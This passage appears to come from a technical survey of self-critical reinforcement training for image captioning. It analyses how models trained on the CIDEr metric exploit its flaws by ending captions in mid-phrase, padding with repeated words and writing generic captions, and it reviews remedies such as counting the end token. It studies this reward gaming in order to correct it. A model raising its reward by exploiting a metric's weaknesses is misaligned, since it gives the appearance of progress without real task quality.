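In 2020, Luo called SCST the new standard for training captioning models, citing ten captioning papers that used it and others that applied it to video captioning, summarization and speech recognition. Sarto, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning*, still described cross-entropy training followed by reinforcement learning on CIDEr as the way almost all captioning models were trained. They said they chose CIDEr because it agrees best with human judgement. On their two graphics cards, cross-entropy training of a standard Transformer model took about a day, and the CIDEr stage took four.

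Their version departs from the original derivation by using the captions that beam search finds instead of random samples, with the average of those captions' scores as the baseline. Beam search always returns the same captions for a given model and image, so the proof that the gradient is correct on average no longer applies.

Scores kept rising after 2017. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, applied the method to two models with Vision Transformer encoders, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, using the average score of seven other samples as the baseline. They also list results for ExpansionNet v2, a 2022 system. The table gives CIDEr scores on the Karpathy test images, and those from Rennie's and Pinto's groups are for greedy decoding.

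| Model | Before CIDEr training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in (Rennie and colleagues) | 99.0 | 111.3 | 12.3 |
| ViT-B (Pinto and colleagues) | 120.0 | 134.5 | 14.5 |
| ViT-L (Pinto and colleagues) | 121.7 | 138.7 | 17.0 |
| ExpansionNet v2 | 128.7 | 143.7 | 15.0 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, the final score rose by about 32 points and the score before CIDEr training rose by about 30. Most of the later progress therefore came from better image encoders and decoders, while CIDEr training kept adding 12 to 17 points. By 2024, a model from Sarto's group scored 124.5 with cross-entropy training alone, more than Rennie's best ensemble had scored with SCST. Every score in the table is also well above the 85.4 that human captions had scored on the COCO server.

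Pinto and colleagues also examined where those points come from. They drew 10,000 captions from a model before and after the CIDEr stage. Fewer than 5 per cent of the earlier captions scored above 125, compared with more than half of the later ones. A pool of more than a hundred samples from the cross-entropy model did contain some very good captions, but they were hard to identify without the references. Choosing the most probable caption from as many as 10,000 samples still gave a much lower score than the tuned model. The CIDEr stage seems mainly to raise the probability of high-scoring captions that the model could already produce. This fits with the failure of REINFORCE from a random start, since the method can only reinforce what the model samples.

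Pinto's group included captioning, the familiar case, for completeness, but their main aim was to show that the same method works on other vision tasks. In object detection, it raised mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure, from 39.2 to 54.3 per cent. They also tuned a model that colors black-and-white photographs, using a reward of their own: the share of vividly colored pixels multiplied by a measure of how varied the hues are. After only 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 0.46 to 0.97. The reward doesn't measure whether the colors are right for the picture. The group acknowledges the general risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the reward's definition without getting better at the task.

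There is less evidence on current practice. *SuperCap* (2025) reports results on the Karpathy split, and *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages* (Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi, 2025), a survey of the field, includes CIDEr among the main metrics. Researchers were therefore still using the benchmark and the metric in 2025. But the survey covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it is a poor guide to how many groups were still training on CIDEr in 2025 or 2026.

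## Captions that end in mid-phrase

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives four examples of captions from an SCST-trained model that end in mid-phrase but have high CIDEr scores: "a tall building with a clock tower with a" (160.1), "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" (146.5), "a person holding a cell phone in a" (132.4) and "a bow of soup with carrots and a" (118.5). All four scored above the model's average of 101.8 and above the 85.4 average for human captions on the COCO server. On the 5,000 validation images, 46.4 per cent of the model's captions had endings like these. The cross-entropy models that Guo's group started from produced none, so the fault arose in the CIDEr stage.

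### Why an unfinished phrase scores more

A caption that ends in mid-phrase can outscore a shorter, complete one because CIDEr-D's length factor depends only on word counts. Against a ten-word reference, a six-word caption gets a factor of $e^{-16/72} = 0.80$ and an eight-word caption gets $e^{-4/72} = 0.95$. The two extra words raise the factor by 18 per cent, whatever they are, so they raise the score as long as they cut the similarity by less than about 15 per cent.

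Extra words lower the similarity least when they are common. Take the reference "a large clock tower in the middle of a city" and the caption "a clock tower in a city". Suppose for simplicity that "a" has a rarity weight of 0, that other function words and pairs of function words ("with", "in", "with a") have a weight of 1, and that every other n-gram has a weight of 6. An n-gram has a weight of 1 if it occurs for a little over a third of the images, and a weight of 6 if it occurs for about one image in 400. The table compares the caption with two longer versions. None of the three captions shares a 4-gram with the reference, so their 4-gram similarity is zero.

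| Caption | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | Average of all four lengths | Length factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clock tower in a city" | 0.772 | 0.563 | 0.177 | 0.378 | 0.801 | 0.303 |
| "a clock tower in a city with a" | 0.768 | 0.502 | 0.144 | 0.354 | 0.946 | 0.335 |
| "a clock tower in a city with a flag" | 0.667 | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.315 | 0.986 | 0.311 |

Adding "with a" lowers the similarity by 6 per cent and raises the product by 11 per cent, even though the reference doesn't contain the word "with". When a reference does contain the phrase in the right place, the gain is much larger. In the four-image collection from the first section, "a clock tower" scores 3.73 for the clock tower picture and "a clock tower with a" scores 5.56, because the fragment matches the start of one reference, "a clock tower with a flag".

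The last row of the table suggests why captions stop just before a noun. "Flag" is a rare word, and if it isn't in the reference, adding it lowers the score by more than the extra length raises it. A correct noun would score higher than either of the other versions, but the fragment is the best choice when the model can't predict which noun should come next. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) found that 89.8 per cent of their own models' unfinished captions ended in "a", which fits this explanation. They didn't test the explanation, though, and found no simple rule for which captions ended in a fragment.

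CIDEr-D's protections against gaming don't prevent these endings. Clipping only affects repeated phrases, and "with a" appears only once. The length factor was meant to stop models from padding their captions, but here it causes padding to raise the score.

When a sampled caption that ends in a fragment scores even slightly higher than the greedy caption, SCST gives a positive weight to every token in the sample, including "with", "a" and the end token. After enough of these updates, the greedy caption ends in "with a" too. A sample that is identical except that it stops properly at "city" then scores below the baseline and becomes less probable.

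### What changes when the end token counts as a word

As a remedy, Rennie and colleagues recommend treating the end token, often written EOS, as one more word when computing the reward. The reference becomes "a large clock tower in the middle of a city EOS", and the caption also gets EOS wherever it stops.

The EOS token has no weight by itself because it occurs in the references for every image, but it affects the score through the longer n-grams that contain it. A caption that stops at "a city" now matches the reference on "city EOS" and "a city EOS", whereas one that stops at "with a" gets no match for "a EOS" or "with a EOS".

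These unmatched n-grams are expensive. In the xmodaler code behind the first section's worked example, an n-gram that occurs in no reference gets the largest weight there is, about 11.6 for the COCO training images. A bad ending therefore does more than miss a match. It adds very heavy n-grams to the caption's list of weights, and the division by the length of that list drags down the credit for everything else. With the end token counted, and a weight of 11.6 for "a EOS" and "with a EOS", the example comes out like this:

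| Caption | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | Average of all four lengths | Length factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clock tower in a city" | 0.772 | 0.629 | 0.298 | 0.425 | 0.801 | 0.340 |
| "a clock tower in a city with a" | 0.768 | 0.356 | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.946 | 0.291 |
| "a clock tower in a city with a flag" | 0.667 | 0.398 | 0.118 | 0.296 | 0.986 | 0.292 |

The short, complete caption now scores clearly higher. The length factors are unchanged because the token adds one word to both the candidate and the reference. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to the token having a higher weight than function words, but strictly this is true of the n-grams that contain the token, not of the token alone.

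However, counting the end-of-sentence token only checks the last few words of a caption, so a tacked-on phrase can still get through if captions commonly end that way. Rennie's systems counted the token, but for the photograph of a boat in a street, one SCST ensemble's first choice was "a statue of a man on a bike with a building", and another's fifth choice was "a scooter parked in front of a building with a building". Neither caption stops in mid-phrase, but "with a building" looks like the same kind of filler with a noun on the end. The photograph was unusual and the researchers printed only a few examples, so it's hard to know how often this happened.

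### The warning in the supplement

Rennie's group described the problem in the supplementary material of the SCST paper, under further training details. They wrote that without the end token, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" "were dominating the metric gains", and that including it "completely resolved this issue". They did not report scores for the two versions or the number of captions affected.

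They also noted that the reward has to cover the first end token the model emits and nothing after it. If the reward leaves out that token, training doesn't teach the model to end its captions, and they run on. If the reward covers later words, training reinforces text that would never be output, because decoding stops at the first end token.

Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017), in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, found the same fault in video captions. Their dataset had 10,000 videos with twenty human captions each. Some of their models' captions broke off early, as in "a girl is applying makeup to her", and others stopped right after "talking to a" or "talking about a". They suspected that the models had trouble predicting the end token, while word pairs such as "to her" and "about a" were common enough in the references to affect the reward. Following Rennie's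 advice, they added the end token to every reference when computing the reward. They say that this largely stopped the incomplete sentences, which is a slightly weaker claim than Rennie's, and they don't give counts either.

Phan's group trained in two stages, and only the second looks vulnerable to this fault. The first used only human captions, each weighted by its CIDEr score against the other captions for the same video. People seldom stop in mid-phrase, so the model had almost no fragments to imitate. This stage raised CIDEr from 47.3 to 49.7. The second stage trained on the model's own samples, as SCST does, and raised the best score to 54.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the stage in which a model can learn to produce fragments that are rare in human captions.

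### How common the endings were

Guo's group was the first of these to publish numbers. They trained an encoder-decoder model with attention and one without, and scored the captions from the SCST version of each before and after deleting the bad endings.

| Model | Cross-entropy | SCST, as generated | SCST, endings deleted | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 | 46.4% |
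| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 43.7% |

SCST had added 12.0 CIDEr points to the plain model's score and 10.6 to the attention model's. Deleting the endings removed 5.7 and 4.9 of those points, nearly half the gain in each case. The other metrics also fell. For the attention model, BLEU-4 dropped from 32.3 to 30.8 and METEOR from 25.2 to 24.1. The fragments had raised these scores too, so checking the CIDEr gain against them would have seemed to confirm it.

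On the COCO server, the same attention model scored 109.3 against the forty-reference captions, and 72.7 per cent of its captions had bad endings. Guo and colleagues don't explain why the rate is so much higher than the 43.7 per cent on their own test images.

Guo's group also don't say whether their reward counted the end token. They write that they followed Rennie's training procedure and built on self-critical.pytorch, an open-source implementation. The token was very likely missing, because Guo's rates of bad endings are close to those Hu's group got without it. Between 47 and 51 per cent of the Hu group's captions ended badly when the reward left out the token, and none did when it was counted. The only evidence that Guo's reward counted the token is that Hu's group classed self-critical.pytorch as counting it, but they inspected a version that they list with a 2020 paper, two years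 after Guo's work.

If that is right, Guo's baseline was SCST without a step that its inventors had called crucial. It would also mean that "half the gain was fragments" describes these two models well but not SCST in general, since Rennie's models counted the token and still gained at least 10 points. Deleting a fragment such as "with a" doesn't recover the useful words that a model could have learned to put there instead.

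### Restricting the words a model may sample

Guo's group dealt with the endings by limiting what the model could sample during the CIDEr stage. They collected every sequence of four words (or three, in another version) from the COCO training captions and discarded those that occurred fewer than five times. Call the remaining set $\mathcal{F}$. At each step, the model may choose word $k$ only if it completes a sequence in the set:

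$$\alpha_t[k] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (w_{t-n+1}, \dots, w_{t-1}, k) \in \mathcal{F} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The end token is one of the possible choices for $k$, so a caption can stop after "tower with a" only if at least five human captions did. The restriction also left the model an average of 56 words to choose from at each step, instead of more than 9,000. Guo's group sampled ten captions per image and updated the model on the best one, which departs from the REINFORCE derivation. They report that training converged almost twice as fast.

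All the bad endings disappeared, but the effect on the scores was less impressive. With four-word sequences, the plain model reached a CIDEr score of 96.7 and the attention model 102.0, which were 0.6 and 1.2 above the baselines with their bad endings deleted. With three-word sequences, both models scored slightly below those baselines. All four restricted models had lower BLEU-4 scores than the baselines with deleted endings. Guo and colleagues say their results are better than the baseline's once its bad endings are removed, which is true of CIDEr with four-word sequences.

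A later addition to the paper, prompted by its reviewers, worked better. It replaces the list of sequences with a small language model trained on the COCO captions, which predicts each word from the whole caption so far and not only the last three words. The captioning model may choose only words to which the language model gives a probability above a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.00005 for the first word and doubles at every step, so by the tenth word it is about 2.6 per cent. The attention model trained this way scored 105.9 with no bad endings, slightly more than the baseline's 105.7 with bad endings. On the COCO server, however, it scored 104.3, five points below the baseline with bad endings and about level with the four-word version (104.7).

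Guo's group also had ten volunteers compare captions from the four-word attention model with captions from the SCST baseline for 200 test images. At least five volunteers judged each image, and they saw the two captions in random order. They preferred the four-word model's caption in 400 comparisons and the baseline's in 251. The other 349 were ties, meaning that both captions were good or both were bad.

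When people had a preference, they chose the readable model over the baseline by about 61 to 39. The margin is smaller than one might expect, given that the baseline leaves more than four in ten captions unfinished. The baseline still won a quarter of the comparisons, perhaps because an unfinished caption that names the right things can be better than a complete sentence about the wrong ones. Because the volunteers saw the baseline's captions with the fragments left on, the test doesn't show whether the restriction works better than deleting the fragments, or than counting the end token, which Guo's group did not try as a separate remedy.

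The restricted model produced new captions more often than the baseline, even though each run of four words had to come from the training data. Guo and colleagues found that 77.8 per cent of its captions did not occur in the training set, compared with 59.3 per cent for the baseline.

### Deleting the endings

Deleting trailing words is the easiest remedy, but how well it works depends on when it is done. Deleting them only after training, as in Guo's comparison, makes the captions read better but leaves the model unchanged.

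Bujimalla, Subedar and Tickoo (2021), in *Partially-Supervised Novel Object Captioning Leveraging Context from Paired Data*, noticed that SCST sometimes produced captions ending in "in", "a" or "with". They removed such words from the end of each caption, both in the SCST stage and when generating the final captions. Their task was to describe objects that don't appear in any training caption, and they held out eight kinds of object, such as pizzas and zebras. The reward combined CIDEr with a score for mentioning the new objects.

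| | CIDEr, images with new objects | SPICE, images with new objects | CIDEr, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without deletion | 101.5 | 19.7 | 110.1 |
| With deletion in training and in use | 103.8 | 20.8 | 110.9 |

SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references. All three scores went up, whereas Guo's models had lost about five points when the endings were deleted only after training. This is likely because a fragment doesn't raise the reward if the code removes it before scoring, so training doesn't encourage the model to produce one, and the model can use the space for something else. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also had slightly different training schedules, which alone could explain a gain of 0.8 on the ordinary images.

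Deletion also needs a list of words, and any list will have gaps. Phan's "a girl is applying makeup to her" ends in "her", which also ends many good sentences. In Hu's output, a final "on" was sometimes acceptable but more often appeared in captions like "a beach with a surfboard on". The end token handles such cases without a list because the reward compares a caption's last words with how people ended theirs.

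### Published systems that left the token out

Six years after Rennie's warning, much of the field's code still left out the end token. Hu and colleagues measured how this affected the scores. They trained a standard Transformer captioning model with cross-entropy, then continued from the same starting point with two versions of SCST, one that counted the end token and one that omitted it. They repeated this with four random seeds. The table gives average CIDEr-D on the Karpathy images.

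| Version | Test | Validation | Bad endings (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counted | 128.9 | 126.9 | none |
| Token left out | 130.9 | 129.8 | 49.6% |
| Token left out, endings deleted afterwards | 127.3 | 126.0 | none |

Leaving out the end-of-sequence token raised the test score for all four seeds, by 2 points on average. With the fragments deleted, the same captions scored about 1.5 points below those of the model that counted the token, so the fragments had raised the score of a slightly worse model. The share of captions with bad endings rose during training and levelled off at about half.

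Hu's experiment is the best available evidence that counting the end token is the remedy. It also gives a lower estimate of how much the fragments add to the CIDEr score. Guo's five or six points are the difference between a faulty model's captions with and without the fragments, which is 3.6 points in Hu's experiment. For a leaderboard, the relevant figure is the advantage over a correctly trained model, which is 2 points in Hu's experiment.

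CIDEr-D uses the references twice, first to count how many images each n-gram occurs for and then to score the caption, and a programmer can leave out the end token at either step. Hu's group tried all four combinations. Counting the token in both places gave ordinary scores and clean captions, while leaving it out of both gave higher scores and bad endings. Counting it in only one place gave lower scores and bad endings, which is worse than leaving it out of both. They don't explain why, but the formula partly explains one of the mixed cases. If the token is missing from the image counts but kept in the scoring, the code treats it as the rarest of words and gives it the top weight, so every finished caption earns a large, meaningless match.

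They then looked for the code of 25 published captioning systems from 2018 to 2022, because the few good captions printed in a paper prove little when half of a faulty model's captions are fine. Twelve systems counted the token, eight left it out, and for five they could find no code. None of the four systems from 2018 and 2019 with readable code left it out, but eight of the sixteen from 2020 onwards did, including all three from 2021. Hu and colleagues think that competition for scores encouraged the practice to spread, since newcomers who compared implementations would tend to pick the one with the higher scores.

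To see how much this could distort the rankings, they retrained three open-source systems without the token.

| System | Test, token counted | Test, token left out | Gain on test | Gain on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet | 127.6 | 131.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| X-Transformer | 131.8 | 133.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| ExpansionNet v2 | 143.7 | 145.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The 4.1 in the abstract by Hu's group is AoANet's gain on the validation images. On the test images, which other papers would report, the gains range from 1.6 to 3.4. ExpansionNet is the group's own system, and its figures come from an ensemble of models.

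These gains are small compared with the 12 to 17 points that CIDEr training adds, but large compared with the differences between leading systems. AoANet led in 2019 and X-Transformer in 2020, with scores of 129.6 and 131.4 by Hu's account, a difference of 1.8. Without the token, AoANet would have caught up with X-Transformer, but its captions would have been worse. Among the 2022 systems in their survey, CaMEL scored 138.9 without the token and PureT scored 138.2 with it. That gap is smaller than any of the gains in the table, so the published scores don't show which system is better.

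### A signature for the training code

Hu's group proposed that researchers state which version they had used, and wrote a Python library, SacreEOS, to make this easy. They did not try to settle which version the field should use, since so many published results already relied on each. They modeled SacreEOS on SacreBLEU, a tool from machine translation, where differences in how people split text into words had made BLEU scores hard to compare.

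The library produces a signature, a short line of text to print beside the results. The signature records whether the reward and the image counts each included the end token, which metric served as the reward and with what settings, which baseline the training used, how many captions it sampled per image, and the version of the library. Researchers with existing code can get a signature by answering a few questions at the command line. Those starting a new project can use the library's own SCST code, which generates the signature automatically and checks for inconsistent settings.

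The documentation of *SacreEOS*, by the same three researchers, includes a small demonstration that trains a model on a sample of COCO with and without the token. It gives the expected output as 531 bad endings without the token and none with it, but warns that the correct version may also produce a few on so little data.

A signature is reliable only if people fill it in correctly, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and it helps only if they print it. Counting bad endings directly would serve the same purpose without anyone having to read code. Some researchers had already begun to report such a measure. *Goal-Driven Text Descriptions for Images* (Luo, 2021) gives a bad-ending rate next to the usual metrics for models that control caption length.

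### Padding with repeated words

COCO references are short and similar in length, and a model can usually match their length by adding two words. Longer references can require more padding. Dos Santos and colleagues trained AoANet with CIDEr-D as the reward on their Portuguese Instagram descriptions, which average about 38 words and vary widely in length. For an aerial photograph of a toll plaza by a bridge, the model wrote a caption that begins, in translation, "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses" and uses the word for "houses" six times in twenty words.

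The length factor explains this too. Against a 38-word reference, a 15-word description gets a factor of $e^{-529/72}$, or about 0.0006, however accurate it is. At 32 words the factor is 0.61, nearly a thousand times higher. Clipping withholds credit for the repeated words and the extra copies dilute the rest, but in the first section's example, saying "clock tower" three times cut the similarity only to a third of its value. The gain from the added length far outweighs that loss.

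CIDEr-R replaces the length factor with a proportional length penalty and a repetition penalty:

$$\text{Pen}_L = e^{-\frac{(l(c) - l(s))^2}{l(s)^2}}, \qquad \text{Pen}_R = \prod_{w \in c} f(w)^{1/l(c)}.$$

The product runs over the distinct words in the caption. If a word also occurs in the reference, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by one plus the difference between its counts in the caption and the reference. Otherwise, $f(w)$ is 1 divided by the number of times the caption uses the word. The metric multiplies the similarity by $\text{Pen}_R^{0.8} \, \text{Pen}_L^{0.2}$, so repetition matters far more than length. The researchers found the exponents by random search.

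The reference caption for the aerial photograph has 23 words. The same model trained on CIDEr-R wrote a 12-word caption in Portuguese that translates roughly as "Aerial photo of a city of Brasília. In the background, a blue sky".

| Caption | Words | CIDEr-D length factor | CIDEr-R combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIDEr-D, with "houses" six times | 20 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Trained on CIDEr-R | 12 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

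Before any comparison of content, CIDEr-D scores the repetitive caption nearly five times as high as the plain one, while CIDEr-R scores the plain one slightly higher. Neither caption mentions the toll plaza or the bridge.

The fault also occurs outside Portuguese and Instagram data. Dos Santos and colleagues kept only the longest reference for each COCO image and dropped the images whose reference was of medium length. A model trained on this data with CIDEr-D described a cat looking at its reflection as "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". The model trained with CIDEr-R produced "a cat sitting in front of a mirror".

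The overall effect of CIDEr-R on caption quality depends on the data. With the single long references, training on CIDEr-R raised SPICE from 22.7 to 23.5. On ordinary COCO it lowered SPICE from 21.1 to 20.3 and CIDEr-D from 120.5 to 116.2, so there is no reason to switch where references are short and plentiful. On the Instagram data, every model scored below 12 on CIDEr-D, a tenth of what the same architecture reaches on COCO. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that training on CIDEr-R makes captions more descriptive, but they base this on metrics and selected examples, without human judges.

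They also tested the metrics on fifteen pairs of captions that they had written by hand. Each pair had one correct caption, one incorrect caption and a single reference. CIDEr-D gave the correct caption the higher score in 1 pair, CIDEr-R in 4 and SPICE in 11. One incorrect caption, which begins "a bird sitting on the on on on cat", scored 201.1 under CIDEr-D, while five sensible descriptions of the same picture scored between 7.5 and 54.7. CIDEr-R gave the incorrect caption 129.6, still higher than its scores for three of the five descriptions.

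## Captions that fit many images

A caption can be complete and correct without distinguishing its image from others. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows a jetliner taking off from a runway and a jet high above the clouds. The paper's CIDEr-trained model captioned both "a large airplane is flying in the sky". Across 5,000 validation images, the model produced only 2,640 different captions. The cross-entropy version produced 2,982, so repeated captions were already common before the CIDEr stage and became somewhat more common after it.

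Stronger models had the same trouble. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) shows four photographs for which a Transformer trained with SCST generated the same sentence. In a later thesis, Luo connected the problem to Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a speaker should be clear and give the right amount of information. A caption that fits hundreds of pictures is true, but it gives too little information.

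### Why averaging favors the plain caption

Vedantam and colleagues asked their workers for captions that would distinguish an image from similar ones and that other people were also likely to write. These two instructions conflict, and averaging over the references rewards only the second.

Suppose a photograph shows a spotted dog on a sofa. Four people write "a dog on a sofa" and a fifth writes "a spotted dog on a sofa". In this example, "dog" and "sofa" each have a rarity weight of 3 (a word that occurs for about one image in 20), "spotted" has a weight of 6 (about one in 400), and "a" and "on" have a weight of 0. If we count only single words, the plain caption's list of weights has length $\sqrt{9+9} = 4.24$ and the detailed one has length $\sqrt{9+9+36} = 7.35$. The similarity between the two is $18 / (4.24 \times 7.35) = 0.577$.

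| Caption | Against each of the four plain references | Against the detailed reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a sofa" | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.915 |
| "a spotted dog on a sofa" | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.662 |

Adding "spotted" to the caption raises its score by 0.423 against the one reference that contains the word and lowers it by 0.423 against each of the other four. With references like these, a detail raises the average score only if at least three of the five people mention it. Scoring longer n-grams also penalizes "spotted", because the word splits the phrase "a dog", which the other four references contain.

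In *Compare and Reweight*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) described the result of CIDEr optimization as an "average" caption, close to all the references. They made the same criticism of cross-entropy training, which also treats the references for an image equally.

### Why the rare-word weights did not prevent it

CIDEr's rarity weights were meant to favor informative words, and a rare word does raise the score more when it matches. But the weight also increases the length of the caption's list, and the formula divides by that length, so a rarer detail lowers the score more against references that lack it. In the example, the plain caption would lead by 0.11 if "spotted" had a weight of 3, by 0.25 at a weight of 6, and by 0.39 at 11.6, the maximum for the COCO training images.

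Real references vary more than these, which helps the detailed caption a little. If each of the five people adds a different detail of weight 6, the plain caption averages 0.577 and the one with "spotted" averages 0.467. The detailed caption can score higher than the plain one if the details are extremely rare and the shared words are common. With weights of 2 for "dog" and "sofa" and 11.6 for each detail, it scores 0.245 and the plain caption scores 0.237. But the model gets that gain only if it produces the exact word that one person chose. With weights of 3 for the shared words and 6 for each detail, a caption with a true detail that nobody mentioned averages only 0.333.

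The weights also measure how rare a word is across the whole collection. "Train" is fairly rare in COCO, so it gets a fairly high weight, but it doesn't help distinguish one photograph of a train from another.

Luo's group found signs that CIDEr training removes this kind of detail. They broke SPICE scores down by type of content. For their attention model, CIDEr training raised the score for objects from 36.4 to 38.4 but lowered the scores for colors from 11.8 to 7.2 and for sizes from 3.7 to 2.4. People agree on the main objects far more often than on whether to mention a color.

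Wang's group asked why reinforcement learning doesn't find the rare words that would raise CIDEr. They speculated that training gets stuck at a solution that uses only frequent words, partly because the references count equally and partly because regularization, which keeps a network simple, favors a small vocabulary. They didn't test either idea. Honda and colleagues offer a more concrete reason, that the model rarely samples uncommon words and so is rarely rewarded for them.

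### Measuring distinctiveness

Researchers measure distinctiveness mainly by retrieval. A separate model, trained to match images with text, ranks all the test images by similarity to a generated caption. Recall at $K$ (R@K) is the percentage of captions whose own image ranks in the top $K$. Wang's group calculated R@K on the 5,000 Karpathy test images for four captioning models, before and after SCST.

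| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, SCST | R@1, cross-entropy | R@1, SCST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 97.9 | 104.4 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Att2in | 110.0 | 118.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| UpDown | 111.3 | 121.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 |
| Transformer | 110.1 | 125.1 | 21.5 | 23.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SCST makes captions less distinctive. This was true of the first three models, whose recall fell while their CIDEr scores rose by 6 to 11 points, but not of the Transformer. Honda's group found a similar drop in recall for Att2in, from 19.0 with cross-entropy to 16.3 with SCST, and a smaller one for UpDown, from 21.8 to 21.1. So CIDEr training did modest damage to the older models, and a better architecture can outweigh it.

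Absolute recall figures depend on the retrieval model. The model Luo's group used ranked the right image first among 5,000 for only 26.1 per cent of human-written captions. Recall figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers used the same retrieval model.

Luo and colleagues also showed Mechanical Turk workers a caption with two similar images, the one it described and a distractor, and asked which image matched better. The 1,000 test pairs came from an earlier study, which had picked images that looked alike and for which a captioning model produced overlapping captions. Five workers judged each pair. Luo's group considered the most reliable figure to be the share of pairs that at least four workers got right, which would be about 19 per cent with random guessing.

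Human captions reached 82.4 per cent, the attention model trained with cross-entropy 59.1, and the CIDEr-trained version 56.0. The people who wrote the captions had not seen the distractors or been told to distinguish similar images. The 23-point gap between the human and cross-entropy captions is far larger than the 3-point gap between the two models. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the 3-point gap is only weak evidence that CIDEr training made the captions harder for people to use.

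### Adding a retrieval term to the reward

If a retrieval model can measure distinctiveness, its verdict can also be part of the reward. Luo's group did this with a model that turns an image $I$ and a caption $c$ into lists of numbers and gives their cosine similarity, $s(I, c)$. They trained it on human captions first, then froze it. For each batch of 128 images, the captioning model samples a caption for every image, and the retrieval model computes the loss

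$$L_{\text{CON}}(c, I) = \max_{c'}\big[m + s(I, c') - s(I, c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[m + s(I', c) - s(I, c)\big]_+ .$$

Here $c'$ runs over the captions of the other images in the batch, $I'$ runs over the other images, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The margin $m$ is 0.2. The loss is zero only when the caption matches its own image better than any mismatched pair by at least that margin. The reward is then

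$$R(c, I) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda \, L_{\text{CON}}(c, I),$$

and the rest of the training is ordinary SCST.

Suppose a generic caption has a similarity of 0.50 to its own image and 0.45 to the closest other image, while the closest other caption has a similarity of 0.40 to this image. The loss is $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$. If a more specific caption reaches 0.60 for its own image and no mismatched pair exceeds 0.35, its loss is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the specific caption can score 0.25 lower on CIDEr (25 points as papers report it) and still get the same reward. With $\lambda = 10$, it can score 2.5 lower, which is more than twice the model's average CIDEr score.

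The table gives the results for the attention model on the validation images. The human test here used 300 pairs.

| Training | CIDEr | Pairs that at least four of five people got right | Different captions for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.8 | 54.6% | 2,982 |
| CIDEr alone | 113.3 | 51.3% | 2,640 |
| CIDEr and retrieval, $\lambda = 1$ | 114.1 | 53.2% | 3,235 |
| CIDEr and retrieval, $\lambda = 5$ | 110.3 | 60.9% | 4,089 |
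| CIDEr and retrieval, $\lambda = 10$ | 105.5 | 65.1% | 4,471 |

A light retrieval term does not lower CIDEr, and on the Karpathy test images it raises the score by less than one point. Luo and colleagues were surprised that adding another term to the reward improved CIDEr, and they guessed that the extra term helps training escape a poor solution. On the 1,000 test pairs, $\lambda = 1$ also raised the human result from 56.0 to 61.7 per cent. A heavy term lowers CIDEr by 8 points on the validation images and 12 on the test pairs, and the model then scores below the cross-entropy version.

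For a photograph of a clock tower, the CIDEr-trained model produced "a clock tower with a clock on the side of it". When the retrieval loss was added with weight $\lambda = 1$, the caption was "a clock tower with bikes on the side of a river", and with $\lambda = 10$ it was "a clock tower with bicycles on the boardwalk". But for an airplane at dusk, the caption at $\lambda = 10$ began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". The retrieval loss does not penalize bad English, so Luo's group never used it alone. They also tried combining it with cross-entropy training, but small values of $\lambda$ had little effect and larger ones suddenly made the output less fluent.

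The retrieval model is an imperfect substitute for a human reader. On the test pairs it identified the right image for 79.8 per cent of the captions from the model with $\lambda = 10$, but for only 74.3 per cent of the human captions. People did better with the human captions, identifying the right image for 82.4 per cent of them and for 64.6 per cent of the model's. Luo's group checked for overfitting with a second, separately trained retrieval model and got nearly the same accuracy. But that model had the same architecture, so the check can't rule out that the captions suited this kind of network better than they suited people.

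Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) developed a similar reward at the same time in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*. Their loss keeps only the half that compares the caption with other images, and their reward is the CIDEr score minus $\alpha$ times that loss. Their training data differed in that half of each batch consisted of COCO images without human captions, which aren't needed to check whether a generated caption retrieves its own image. Those images contributed only the retrieval reward.

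It also let Liu's group choose difficult distractors. A random batch mostly contains images that are easy to tell apart, so they built batches of unlabeled images that resembled a given caption. The closest matches were a bad choice because many of them did fit the caption, and a model shouldn't lose reward for a caption that is true of both images. Drawing from the images ranked 100th to 1,000th in resemblance worked best.

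| Training | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| CIDEr alone | 112.7 |
| With retrieval reward, captioned images only | 114.6 |
| With unlabeled images, distractors chosen at random | 114.6 |
| With unlabeled images, distractors from the top 100 | 114.1 |
| With unlabeled images, distractors ranked 100 to 1,000 | 117.1 |

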